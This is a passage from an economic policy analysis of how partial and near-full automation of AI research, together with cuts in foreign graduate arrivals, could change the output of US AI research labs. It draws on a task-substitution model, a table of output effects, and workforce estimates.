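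*L* is the number of researchers, and *X* is the amount of work AI supplies, measured in researchers. The elasticity σ sets how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which means this substitution is not very easy. Once α passes *X*/(*L* + *X*), AI can do so many of the tasks that people and AI become interchangeable, and output is *L* + *X*.

The table applies the model to a case in which AI does the work of nine researchers for every human researcher. The last column uses the 29 percent loss from the first example.

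| Share of tasks AI can do | Output added by one more researcher (1 = without AI) | Output lost with 29% fewer researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 29% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 28% |
| 50% | 3.4 | 24% |
| 80% | 2.7 | 10% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 3% |

Partial automation of research makes each researcher more valuable, and a smaller inflow does nearly as much harm as before. When research is almost fully automated, a smaller inflow hardly matters. People who expect researchers to become more valuable and people who expect labs to need fewer of them could therefore both be right, at different times.

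The model treats all researchers as equally good and leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If the last tasks left to people are also the hardest, the best researchers could gain much more than the table implies, while ordinary ones gain little. These tasks may include choosing which experiment to run next, but AI is improving at that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of such choices at difficult points in real research. Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

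In the data Tadepalli uses, hiring had not yet fallen, and OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. But those figures include people who don't do research, and they mostly predate the rapid automation of 2026.

New graduates may be the first to find fewer jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey experiment, asked people whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, and found them less willing to use AI when the tasks were complex. This is mildly encouraging for people with AI doctorates, whose work is complex, but the survey measured intentions and was not about AI labs. If labs stopped hiring new PhDs, foreign graduates would have no employer to sponsor them, and the inflow would fall even under generous visa rules.

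### What a long-run forecast depends on

The closest published estimate covers science and technology as a whole. Clemens and colleagues calculate that a lasting one-third cut in foreign graduates would shrink the highly skilled science and technology workforce by 6.2 percent, and the part with doctorates by 11.4 percent. They call this a scenario rather than a prediction. One of them later wrote, in a summary published by the Hoover Institution, that the new policies will reduce the supply of foreign graduates by at least a third.

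The loss could be larger in AI. About 65 percent of top-tier researchers in America earned their first degree abroad. If nearly all of them came through American universities, cutting arrivals by a third would eventually shrink the pool by about 22 percent. If 5 percent of researchers left each year and the pool would otherwise have stayed the same size, the loss after ten years would be about 9 percent, or less after allowing for the years students spend on a doctorate before joining the pool. The loss would come sooner in a fast-growing field, where recent arrivals make up more of the pool.

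Head counts also don't show which researchers stay away. Suppose the best 100 of 1,000 arrivals do half of the group's important work. Losing 500 people would then cut the total by 28 percent if none of the best 100 were among them, and by 72 percent if all were. High fees might keep out mainly the weaker candidates, whereas better jobs in China might keep the strongest at home.

Beyond about ten years, the pace of automation may matter more than either arrivals or exits. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating with no growth in researchers or computing power. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat that figure as a probability, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast automated AI research. How quickly AI becomes cheaper to run on tasks it can already do is the most important unknown in the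 simulations, accounting for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress keeps accelerating, compared with 11 percent for the growth of research staff.
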